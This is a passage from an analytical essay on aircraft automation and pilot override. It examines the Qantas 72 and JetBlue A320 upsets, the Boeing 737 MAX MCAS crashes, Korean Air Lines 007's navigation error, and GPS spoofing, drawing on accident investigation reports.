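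It is less clear that the pilots saved the aircraft. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that this software fault could have led to a worse outcome. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected any spike that lasted longer than one second. When Airbus simulated a false dive just above 500 feet with no response from the crew, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet.

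Autopilot 2 might also have done some of the flying. It relied mainly on unit 2, and in the 15 seconds it was engaged, it had begun to return the aircraft to its assigned altitude. But an autopilot holds an altitude and a course, so it would not have decided to land early because people were hurt, and it would not have expected a third dive after the first two.

### JetBlue 1230

The JetBlue flight was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the plane lost about 100 feet. Its account, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people aboard.

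The French investigation bureau, the BEA, used information from the American authorities for its short notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. According to the notice, the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, the computers that move the elevators and ailerons to control pitch and roll.

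The pilots diverted to Tampa, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. They did not have to recover the aircraft because the autopilot was already doing so, and flying by hand would probably have gained nothing. The autopilot recovered quickly, but still too late to prevent injuries to 22 people. In both dives, most of the injuries happened before a pilot could have recognised what was happening.

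On 28 November, before the investigators had finished, Airbus told airlines to change the computers or their software, and European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were affected. Within days, fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. The report mentions the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, a concern from Airbus's own assessment. The investigation was still open in late August 2026, and the NTSB had not named a cause.

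### Radiation and bit flips

Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. The mechanism is well known, and the ATSB's interim report on Qantas 72, also called *In-flight upset* (2009), had described it. Particles from the Sun and deep space strike the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. One of these can hit a memory chip or processor and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset, or a bit flip. Restarting the equipment usually clears the error.

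Suppose a computer stores an angle of 2 degrees as the binary number 000010. If a particle flips the leftmost digit, the number becomes 100010, which is 34. Nothing about the new number shows that it is wrong. Designers can add extra digits that reveal a change, or run the same calculation on separate hardware and compare the answers. These checks protect only the data and calculations they cover.

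It is doubtful that the Sun was responsible. The solar activity most likely to flip bits is a proton event, a burst of high-energy particles from the Sun, and the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC notes in *Single Event Upset* that none was in progress on 30 October. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. A severe solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level on 11 November, but that was 12 days after the dive.

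Whether a solar storm or an ordinary cosmic ray caused the dive affects how airlines can prevent another. They could fly lower or delay flights during solar storms, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so only a change to the computers would help against them. Airbus required such a change anyway.

The evidence for a particle of either kind is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip. That method works only if the list of possible causes is complete. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus reject the radiation explanation. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot fault during ELAC switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. No court or investigator has confirmed this. Both explanations could be partly true, since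 a bit flip might trigger a switchover.

A bit flip may also have started the trouble on Qantas 72. The ATSB's final report says only that there was too little evidence to decide, although SIDC writes that the ATSB thought a bit flip extremely unlikely. The ATSB judged the other triggers it examined unlikely, including software bugs, temperature, vibration and interference from a naval radio station near Learmonth.

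### Better software, or a pilot for the next fault

Engineers fixed both problems, and anyone who cites these flights as a reason to keep pilots has to account for that. On the A330, Airbus kept the average of units 1 and 2, dropped the 1.2-second hold and added further consistency checks. The ATSB's record of the repair, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, shows that Qantas's whole A330 fleet had the new software by November 2009. The software blocks the false angle before the elevators move, which no pilot could do. If spikes 1.2 seconds apart were the only danger, there would be no case for keeping a pilot to handle them.

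The usual answer is that the next fault is unknown, and the history of the 1.2-second hold supports this. Airbus had added the hold to fix an earlier fault. It originally planned to use the A320's method of checking angle of attack on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand vanes were briefly wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the method and chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value. After each hold, the computers had to take a fresh value before starting another, which created the gap.

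Airbus had considered spikes from a single air-data unit and concluded that the new method could handle them. Its safety assessment of the flight controls ran to more than 2,000 pages and listed a dive "that cannot be counteracted by the crew". But the engineers found only one possible cause, two units giving false angles of attack at the same time, and put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

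By the time of the ATSB's report, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours with one such dive, a rate of about 3.6 per hundred million hours. This was within the certification limit of one per ten million hours for an effect of this severity, but about 36 times Airbus's own limit of one per billion. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, but the calculation had also left out the failure that occurred, which was a larger problem.

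Other aircraft had different faults. The A320 never had the 1.2-second hold, so the Qantas spikes would not have affected it much, but an A320 also dived 17 years later. SIDC mentions that some A320s went back to a safe version of their software, which suggests that an update had introduced the weakness. The ATSB (2008) had traced a 2005 upset on a Boeing 777 to a software fault in another manufacturer's air-data unit. Mike Walker, who led the Qantas investigation, told Flight Safety Australia that his team had wanted to know how engineers could build a system to handle failures nobody had imagined. He thinks automatic protections are a benefit overall, but that added complexity can add risk.

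Pilots and automation can both be general defences against unknown faults, so the fact that such faults will occur isn't enough to favour pilots. JetBlue's autopilot returned the aircraft to level flight although nobody had planned for that particular failure. The time available matters more. In the first two seconds on Qantas 72, only better software could have helped. In the 50 minutes or so from then until landing, the crew faced contradictory warnings and a fault that no checklist covered, so it was useful to have a person who could disregard the warnings.

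How well a pilot does this also depends on preparation. Sullivan said that nothing in his airline training had helped him on Qantas 72. John Frearson, a former head of flight simulation at Australia's aviation regulator, thought such a rare event was unlikely to become a centrepiece of training, but he saw value in practising unexpected scenarios. Australia has since required operators of large aircraft to train crews in recovering from upsets, including how to manage startle. Sullivan's worries about automated flight technology grew after the two 737 MAX crashes, which, like Qantas 72, involved false angle-of-attack readings.

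Pilots can also handle a known fault while engineers are still writing the software to fix it. On 15 October 2008, eight days after the dives, Airbus sent A330 operators a procedure for crews to follow if the same fault indications appeared. Qantas's A330s did not all have the new software until November 2009. On 27 December 2008, an air-data unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way, but that aircraft did not dive. This may have been because the spikes did not fall 1.2 seconds apart, as was evidently the case in 2006, when there was no procedure.

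## The Boeing 737 MAX: three crews and a false angle-of-attack reading

The false angles on Qantas 72 came in spikes of less than a second, and people had hit the ceiling before the pilots could react. On three Boeing 737 MAX 8 flights in 2018 and 2019, one angle-of-attack sensor on each plane read too high from take-off until the end of the flight, so the pilots had minutes to notice and respond. One crew landed safely, but the other two lost control and 346 people died.

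The three flights are unusually easy to compare because on each one a false reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor made the same software repeatedly push the nose down, and the same pair of switches could stop it. The crews differed in whether and when they used the switches, and in how far out of balance the aircraft was by then.

### How MCAS worked and how pilots could stop it

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines have larger fans than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to counter this tendency. Boeing first intended MCAS for medium Mach numbers and later extended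 it to low ones.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the main horizontal surface of the tail. A pilot who pulls the control column moves only the elevators, at the stabiliser's rear edge. Trimming moves the whole stabiliser so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. When MCAS trimmed the nose down, the pilots could still hold the nose up with the column, but they had to keep pulling while the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had put it.

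MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully up, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on the Mach number. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. It trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, and moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on their control wheels. But if the angle still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. If the sensor was stuck at a false high angle, this could repeat indefinitely.

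Each of these movements was large. The EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives the stabiliser's scale as 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17. The first MCAS activation on Ethiopian 302 moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. A second movement of that size, with no correction in between, would have moved it to the fully nose-down position.

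To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to use two cutout switches on the stand between their seats, a step in the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser (one that moves when it should not). The switches disconnect the trim motor from both the automation and the pilots' own trim switches, so the crew then has to trim by turning a wheel by hand. This prevents MCAS from moving the stabiliser any further, but also removes the quickest way to reverse the movement it has already caused.

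### Lion Air 043

The first crew encountered the fault on 28 October 2018. The NTSB's account of this flight and the next relies on the preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose came up for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the rest of the flight. The left-hand airspeed and altitude readings were also lower than those on the right, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. The faulty sensor had produced what looked like three separate problems, none of them related to the stabiliser.

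After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. This test showed that the electric trim was responsible without requiring anyone to know why.

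The crew went through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, conflicting altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser, and flew the rest of the way using the manual trim wheel. They had not heard of MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the manuals and training. But a third pilot was in the cockpit. The NTSB credits the captain with moving the switches and does not describe what the third pilot contributed. Someone with no flying to do may notice a pattern in the trim more easily, so the flight is uncertain evidence of what two pilots would have managed alone.

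After landing, the captain told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that gives the controls their feel. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic trim or the cutout switches. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) calls the defect entry incomplete and finds that nobody fixed the fault, which had appeared after engineers installed a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The next crew took off with the same sensor and no record of the remedy that had saved this flight.

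### Lion Air 610

A different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next day. Again the stick shaker started during take-off and the left-hand speed and altitude readings were too low. The first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar display showed, and later asked for the speed. It was sensible to seek an outside source to settle the disagreement, but the controller's answers could not reveal anything about the trim.

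Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed up, MCAS acted again about five seconds later, and they trimmed up once more. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps fully up. The crew had accidentally found a second way to switch off a system they did not know existed. They had no reason to connect the flaps with the trimming, and they raised the flaps again.

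Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time with their trim switches, but they did not fully undo the last few movements. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

This crew repeatedly overrode the automation with success for several minutes, which may have made the trim seem like a nuisance they could manage while they dealt with the airspeed. But an override that pilots have to repeat is much less reliable than one they perform once. For example, a hypothetical crew that fully corrects 98% of automatic trim movements has only about a two-in-three chance of correcting 20 in a row (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Using the cutout switches at any point would have stopped these movements.

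### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway-stabiliser procedure to cover false angle-of-attack data. It required pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The pilots of Ethiopian 302, unlike the two Lion Air crews, flew after regulators had published a remedy.

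The third crew left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in all. The table follows the EAIB's chronology, with times measured from when the left sensor began to malfunction, just after lift-off.

| Minutes and seconds | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor soon reads 74.5°, while the right peaks at 15.3°; the stick shaker starts | The captain lowers the nose from 15° to about 7–8° |
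| 0:12 to 0:39 | The autopilot refuses twice, then engages | The captain asks what is going on and keeps trying the autopilot |
| 1:01 | | The captain calls for flaps up |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects itself | The captain pulls the column back |
| 1:16 | First MCAS movement, 4.6 to 2.1 units | The captain reports flight control problems and later trims up for two seconds, to 2.3 |
| 1:38 | Second MCAS movement | The captain trims up for nine seconds, again to 2.3 |
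| 1:54 | | The crew cuts off the electric trim |
| 1:59 | MCAS commands more trim, but the stabiliser does not move | Both pilots pull |
| 2:37 | Airspeed passes the 340-knot limit | Each pilot calls out the speed |
| 3:03 to 3:12 | | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working |
| About 4:27 | Electric trim works again | The captain trims up twice, briefly, and the crew tries the autopilot |
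| 4:37 | Last MCAS movement, 2.3 to 1 unit | Both pilots pull |
| 5:00 | The recording ends with the nose more than 40° down | |

The crew found the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The first officer suggested them twice, and the captain agreed at once. The switches worked, since the next MCAS command had no effect. Up to this point the pilots had done what the argument for override requires, which is to notice that the automation is doing something wrong and choose the control that will stop it.

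But the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, so the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes to keep the nose up. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The aircraft was getting faster, which increased the air loads on the tail. The first officer could not trim with the wheel, and the crew eventually restored the electric trim, which also brought back MCAS. MCAS acted five seconds after the captain's second brief trim input.

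The false angle had meanwhile affected several other systems. It made the left-hand computer calculate a minimum safe speed above the aircraft's maximum speed of 340 knots, and the crew received no alert that this was impossible. The captain's speed scale filled from end to end with the red and black stripes that mark speeds to avoid. When the autopilot was on, it lowered the nose to reach the false minimum speed. The autothrottle stopped receiving valid commands because the two airspeed readings differed, and the only sign of this was a mode label that failed to change.

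An angle of 74.5 degrees is as absurd in a climbing airliner as the 40-degree reading from the bent vane in the first section, and software could have rejected it. The crew had less information. The first officer read out an anti-ice caution within seconds of the failure, but the pilots didn't find the words "left alpha vane", which named the faulty sensor, until they called the caution up again about four minutes later. The last MCAS movement began about half a minute after that.

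### What Boeing had assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. For normal flight, Boeing rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The "major" rating meant that the hazard would be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's work. The rating mattered because it determines how strict the safety requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

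The "major" rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB lists. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure. It also assumed that this would not take exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorised.

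Boeing checked the rating with pilots in an engineering simulator, moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have triggered the stick shaker and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The test pilots therefore faced a single fault with plain symptoms. On the actual flights, the crews had been dealing with other warnings since take-off when MCAS activated.

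In Boeing's defence, the assumptions agreed with the FAA's rules and guidance, and the company used them for all its models. The FAA's flight-test guide said designers could assume a pilot would trim away heavy forces at once. The expectation was not absurd, since the crew of Lion Air 043 stopped MCAS with the checklist Boeing had in mind, though they had never heard of the system. But none of the three crews used the checklist when MCAS first moved the stabilizer, and one crew never used it.

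The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a statement that neither of the crews that crashed had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess hazards on every American airliner type, not only the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a fault could cause. It also wanted the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that show a crew which action comes first. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 no way to estimate the probability of human error with a given design.

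This history exposes a weakness in the first section's inequality, which treats f, the rate of dangerous undetected faults, as independent of the crew's chances of catching them. On the MAX the two were connected, because Boeing expected pilots to cope and so gave the hazard a milder rating, which made it easier to accept a design that depended on one sensor. A pilot's ability to override can make flying more dangerous if engineers count on it when deciding which faults to accept. For example, if designers accept ten times as many faults because they expect crews to catch them all, but crews catch only half, five times as many aircraft crash as would have crashed with the original number of faults and no intervention.

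### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Those included the sensor and the incomplete defect entry, so the airline's maintenance and reporting contributed to the crash, as did the software.

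The Ethiopian report emphasized the manufacturer's role. The EAIB attributed the loss of control to MCAS's reliance on a single false angle-of-attack reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces contributing factors from the report, including a missing alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, training material that did not cover MCAS, Boeing's failure to answer the airline's safety questions, and a failure to give crews procedures for MCAS. The last criticism is only partly fair, because four months before the crash the FAA's directive had set out how to respond to MCAS's effects.

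The American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, thought the report said far too little about the pilots. BEA (2023) says that it and the NTSB saw a draft from January 2021 and asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. The changes did not satisfy them, so they asked the EAIB to append their comments. The EAIB published the report in December 2022 without directly including the BEA's comments.

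The BEA was most concerned with the 76 seconds, by the EAIB's times, before MCAS acted. When the stick shaker starts, pilots are supposed to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle, and lower the nose, all from memory. The BEA, quoted by AIN (2023), says the crew only lowered the nose. They left the autothrottle on, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. FlightGlobal reports that the BEA also criticised the crew for not applying checklists, not reducing thrust and making too little use of the electric trim. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some of those involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance contributed even more to the sequence than the design did.

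The aircraft was not actually stalling, so the stall procedure was the wrong response. But the BEA's point about the autothrottle and thrust still holds. An aircraft with its nose lowered and its engines near take-off power picks up speed, and that speed later made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. A crew that had controlled the thrust in the first minute would probably have had less difficulty in the third.

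The criticism about trim is also strong. The EAIB's figures suggest that the captain trimmed at roughly 0.2 units per second, undoing about seven seconds of MCAS in nine seconds. He would have needed about 11 seconds more to bring the stabiliser from 2.3 units back to 4.6, where it was before MCAS first moved it. MCAS could not have acted while he held the switches, and if the crew had then cut off the trim within five seconds, they would hardly have needed the wheel.

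None of this excuses the design. A crew that makes several mistakes while handling a false stall warning should still be able to land safely, and without MCAS this one very likely could have, since the aircraft was climbing normally when the trouble began. The pilots' errors and Boeing's were each harmful mainly because of the other's. The EAIB chose to leave the crew's part largely unexamined, which makes it harder to learn what a better-prepared crew would have done in the same five minutes.

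### The redesign

After the Lion Air investigation ended, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It now acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. It responds to a false angle only once, instead of repeatedly. The total trim it can apply is also limited, so the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have prevented both crashes without help from a pilot. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by up to 59 on Ethiopian 302, so even a crude comparison would have detected the fault. Two readings alone don't show which sensor is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree, because pilots can fly a 737 without it in ordinary conditions. Airbus engineers had a harder problem on the A330, whose flight computers needed an angle of attack all the time and had to choose among three readings.

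The other two changes matter if both sensors go wrong together, for instance by freezing at the same angle. The readings would then agree and MCAS would push the nose down, but only once, and a pilot could pull it back up. This restores what Boeing's supporters had always claimed for its soft limits, that a pilot who pulls hard enough will override them. Boeing said that the new software would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever occurring again, which is a credible promise but covers only one known fault.

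### "Wrong, strong, and silent"

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with complex technology, think fixing MCAS leaves the main danger in place. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), they describe MCAS as a literal-minded machine. They take the idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 of machines that cannot detect when their model of the world is wrong. MCAS did what would have been right if the aircraft's nose had been too high, but it wasn't.

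Dekker and Woods argue that such a mismatch becomes dangerous when the automation is also strong, silent and difficult to direct. Strong automation has the authority to act on its own. Silent automation does not let the crew easily see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Automation is difficult to direct if the crew cannot quickly get it to do something else. MCAS was all three. It could outlast a pilot's corrections, it was missing from the manuals, and the way to stop it also disabled the pilots' electric trim. Dekker and Woods add that the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on 80% of the MAX fleet, and that the FAA learned of this only after the first crash.

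Dekker and Woods reject the defence that, because its software followed its specification, the automation did not fail. The sensors, the alerts and the crew's means of stepping in are also parts of the system, and designers who leave them out will overrate its reliability. They report that in 2015 a Boeing employee with certification duties asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS, and that company test pilots dismissed the concern. Dekker and Woods want every organisation that builds powerful automation to treat its misbehaviour, whatever its cause, as one of the main failures to analyse and test for.

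Dekker and Woods's useful point for the argument about override is that a crew's chances of noticing, deciding and acting depend heavily on the design. In its safety assessment, Boeing treated those chances as a fact about trained pilots. The three MAX flights fit Dekker and Woods's view better, since the same software defeated crews who responded quite differently. But Dekker and Woods give no rates, so their paper cannot show how often strong automation goes wrong compared with how often it prevents a crash. Calling MCAS "silent" is also a slight exaggeration, since Boeing had counted on pilots seeing the trim wheel turn, and the Lion Air 043 crew did eventually notice that the aircraft was trimming itself.

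They also go too far in saying that the Ethiopian crew's only option was to switch the electric trim back on. The pilots could have reduced thrust, and once the trim was working again the captain could have held his switches for longer. Dekker and Woods would answer that analysts find these options afterwards, with time and knowledge that the crew did not have. This answer has some merit for the 11 seconds of extra trimming. The captain released his switches just after the ground-proximity warnings stopped. To keep holding them, he would have had to foresee that the cutout, a second or so later, would leave him with a manual trim wheel that his first officer could not turn.

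## Wrong positions: Korean Air Lines 007 and false satellite signals

On 31 August 1983 (1 September local time), Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, strayed over Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people aboard. The crew never noticed that they were off course, although they had three working navigation systems and more than five hours in a quiet cockpit. The 737 MAX crews, by contrast, had minutes to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded.

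An aircraft flies just as smoothly in the wrong position as in the right one, so the error is hard to notice. On Flight 007, the navigation data were correct, but the pilots did not check them closely enough. Since late 2023, false satellite signals have caused many crews' displays to show wrong positions.

### A heading held for five hours

Each of the 747's three inertial navigation systems calculated the aircraft's position from gyroscopes and accelerometers, as Apollo's computer did, without outside signals. A switch set the autopilot either to follow the route the crew had entered or to hold a compass heading. According to ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993), which used the recovered flight recorders, the autopilot held a heading for almost the whole flight.

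The pilots engaged the autopilot in heading mode about two minutes after take-off. Controllers cleared them to fly directly to Bethel, a radio beacon in western Alaska, and they turned to a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees. They were then supposed to turn the autopilot switch to its inertial setting. ICAO concluded that they either left it in heading mode or turned it when the aircraft was already too far from the route. The autopilot would start following the route only within 7.5 nautical miles of it. Farther away, the inertial mode was "armed" but not active, and the autopilot kept holding the heading. The panels in front of the pilots had a label for the inertial mode but none for heading mode.

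The recorder gives good evidence for this explanation. An inertial system steers by true north, and the difference between true and magnetic north changed by more than 30 degrees between Anchorage and Sakhalin. Under inertial control, the magnetic heading would have changed too, but the recorded heading stayed constant. The constant heading also counts against a theory that the pilot James Albright considers plausible in *Case Study Korean Air Lines 007*. In that theory, the crew forgot to enter new waypoints into the inertial systems, which held only nine at a time, and the aircraft turned straight for Seoul when they ran out. An inertial system would still have been steering, so the magnetic heading would have changed.

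The table shows how the error grew. The last distance is from Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993), and the others are from ICAO.

| Hours and minutes after take-off | Place | Distance off route | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:27 | Near Cairn Mountain | 6 nautical miles | The inertial systems' reading of distance off route |
| 0:49 | Bethel | 12 nautical miles | The direction and distance of the Bethel beacon |
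| 1:32 | Waypoint NABIE | 60 nautical miles | The distance to a beacon on St. Paul Island |
| 2:58 | Waypoint NEEVA | 160 nautical miles | Bearings from a beacon at Shemya |
| 5:26 | Near Sakhalin | About 360 miles | Another crew's wind report, 21 minutes earlier |

Between NABIE and NEEVA, the aircraft moved 100 nautical miles sideways in 86 minutes, at about 70 knots. For a jet cruising at 480 knots, that is an error in direction of about eight degrees. Nobody could have felt it, and the night was dark, with cloud below.

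### Displays that looked right

The crew kept reporting their position at each waypoint, and the reports sounded normal because the inertial systems registered a waypoint as passed when the aircraft drew level with it, however far to one side the aircraft was. The systems also calculated the time remaining along the planned route, so the minutes counted down to zero as usual.

The distance to the waypoint was measured from the aircraft's actual position, so it reflected the error, but only slightly at first. If an aircraft has L nautical miles to go along the route and is x miles to one side of it, the distance to the waypoint is √(L² + x²). With 300 miles to go, being 50 miles off route adds only 4 miles to the display, and being 100 miles off adds 16. The discrepancy becomes obvious close to the waypoint, where an aircraft passing 60 miles to one side shows zero minutes but 60 miles to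 go. A light came on shortly before each waypoint to prompt the crew to look. Navigation manuals of the time called for crews to compare their coordinates with the clearance at that moment and then plot their position on a chart, but nothing suggests that this crew did either.

The crew had other cues that they were off course. The pointer showing deviation from the route would have been at its limit, and the aircraft did not make the small turns due at each waypoint. The weather radar could map coastlines up to 200 nautical miles away, and Korean crews commonly used it to check their navigation, but ICAO concluded that it was either not working properly or not being used for this. The crew also had trouble reaching Anchorage by short-range radio, and Korean Air Lines 015, a flight some minutes behind, had to relay their reports.

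That other crew came closest to uncovering the error. About 20 minutes before the attack, they asked Flight 007 why they had a tailwind it lacked and were catching up. The two crews believed they were on the same route, four minutes and 2,000 feet apart, but reported winds from nearly opposite directions. After a pause, someone on Flight 007 answered, "maybe it can be so." The pilots noticed the oddity but accepted it instead of looking for a cause.

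Nobody outside the aircraft corrected the crew either. Radar recorded the aircraft 12 nautical miles north of its route at Bethel. The radar's display was near the Anchorage controller, but it was not certified for separating civil aircraft and the controller did not have to watch it. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been in the area earlier, and Soviet commanders mistook the airliner for an RC-135. They interpreted its routine climb to 35,000 feet as evasion. ICAO found from the recordings that they never called the airliner on the distress frequency.

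ICAO thought the crew might have been tired from repeated changes of time zone and content to accept the waypoint signals. Other crews had made the same mistake. In May 1983, one crew strayed 250 nautical miles off its route and missed the error at two waypoints. In September, another 747 drifted about 60 miles over about two hours before the flight engineer questioned its position. Most such errors stayed below 60 miles, so n, the probability that the crew notices, was well above zero for them. But noticing could take hours, and the time a crew had depended on what lay beside the route.

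A sudden error in the same region had a different outcome in 1989. Albright was flying a US Air Force 747 from Anchorage to Tokyo, about 100 nautical miles from Kamchatka, when it turned sharply towards the peninsula. He disconnected the autopilot and steered back at once, before anyone knew the cause. A navigator had typed W instead of E for a longitude, which put the next waypoint behind the aircraft. The computer had accepted the entry because it was a valid position. Billings's proposed software check for a west longitude among east ones, described in the first section, would have flagged the entry before the aircraft turned.

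The same kind of software could have helped Flight 007. The 747 already had the data needed to warn the crew that it was holding a heading while moving farther from its programmed route. By the time ICAO reported, most newer aircraft at least displayed the heading mode, but pilots can still miss the display, as later cases of mode confusion on approach show.

### How a false signal becomes a false position

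Satellite navigation should make an error like Flight 007's easier to see, because the display shows the aircraft on a moving map. A GPS receiver uses the travel times of signals from several satellites to calculate its position and the exact time. The signals are extremely weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can interfere with them.

Deliberate interference with satellite signals is either jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out the signals with stronger ones, and the receiver loses its position. Avionics generally detect this and often alert the crew, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver continues to give a position, but the position is false. CANSO says that current avionics do not detect spoofing automatically and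 give the crew no specific alert.

A spoofing transmitter sends signals in the same format as the real ones, but stronger. The receiver locks on to them and calculates a position from their timing. It can compare the satellites and reject one that disagrees with the rest, but this check fails when a spoofer imitates a whole set of satellites that agree. The receiver then reports a wrong position that is still valid data in the sense used earlier. This is the shared error that voting between sensors cannot detect.

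Aviation Week's *Spoofing* describes how the receiver then passes the false position to other equipment, often with a false date, time and altitude. The flight management computer may place the aircraft far from its route, and an autopilot following the route will turn to correct the apparent error. The aircraft's clock may also jump. Systems for exchanging text messages with controllers put the aircraft's time on each message, so a ground computer may reject the time as impossible and end the connection. This automatic reasonableness check works because the ground computer has its own clock.

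The inertial systems should provide such a second source in the cockpit, but on many newer aircraft GPS continually corrects the inertial position for drift. CANSO lists these hybrid systems among those that spoofing can affect. A false GPS position can then distort the inertial estimate that pilots would use to check it. Unlike Apollo 11's two altitudes, two positions that agree on a modern display may both rely on the same false signal.

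False signals may also cause trouble after the aircraft has left the affected area. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), by a network of people in international flight operations, warns that a receiver may then look normal but still contain false data. A crew could fly a satellite-guided approach hours later using a false position that they had good reason to trust.

### How common it has become

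OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected an average of 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 in the first half of the year. Researchers in Zurich and the company SkAI Data Services, quoted by The Wall Street Journal (2024), counted more than 1,100 a day in August. CANSO attributes a count of more than 3,000 a day for that month to OPSGROUP, which may be higher because it includes jamming. All the counts rise steeply, but none is precise enough to use as a rate in the inequality.

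CANSO's April 2026 guide still reports thousands of interference events every day. It lists the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East, the Black Sea, the Baltic, the Arctic, India and Pakistan, and Myanmar among the areas most affected recently. ICAO's 42nd Assembly adopted a resolution that recognised the growing risk and urged states to act.

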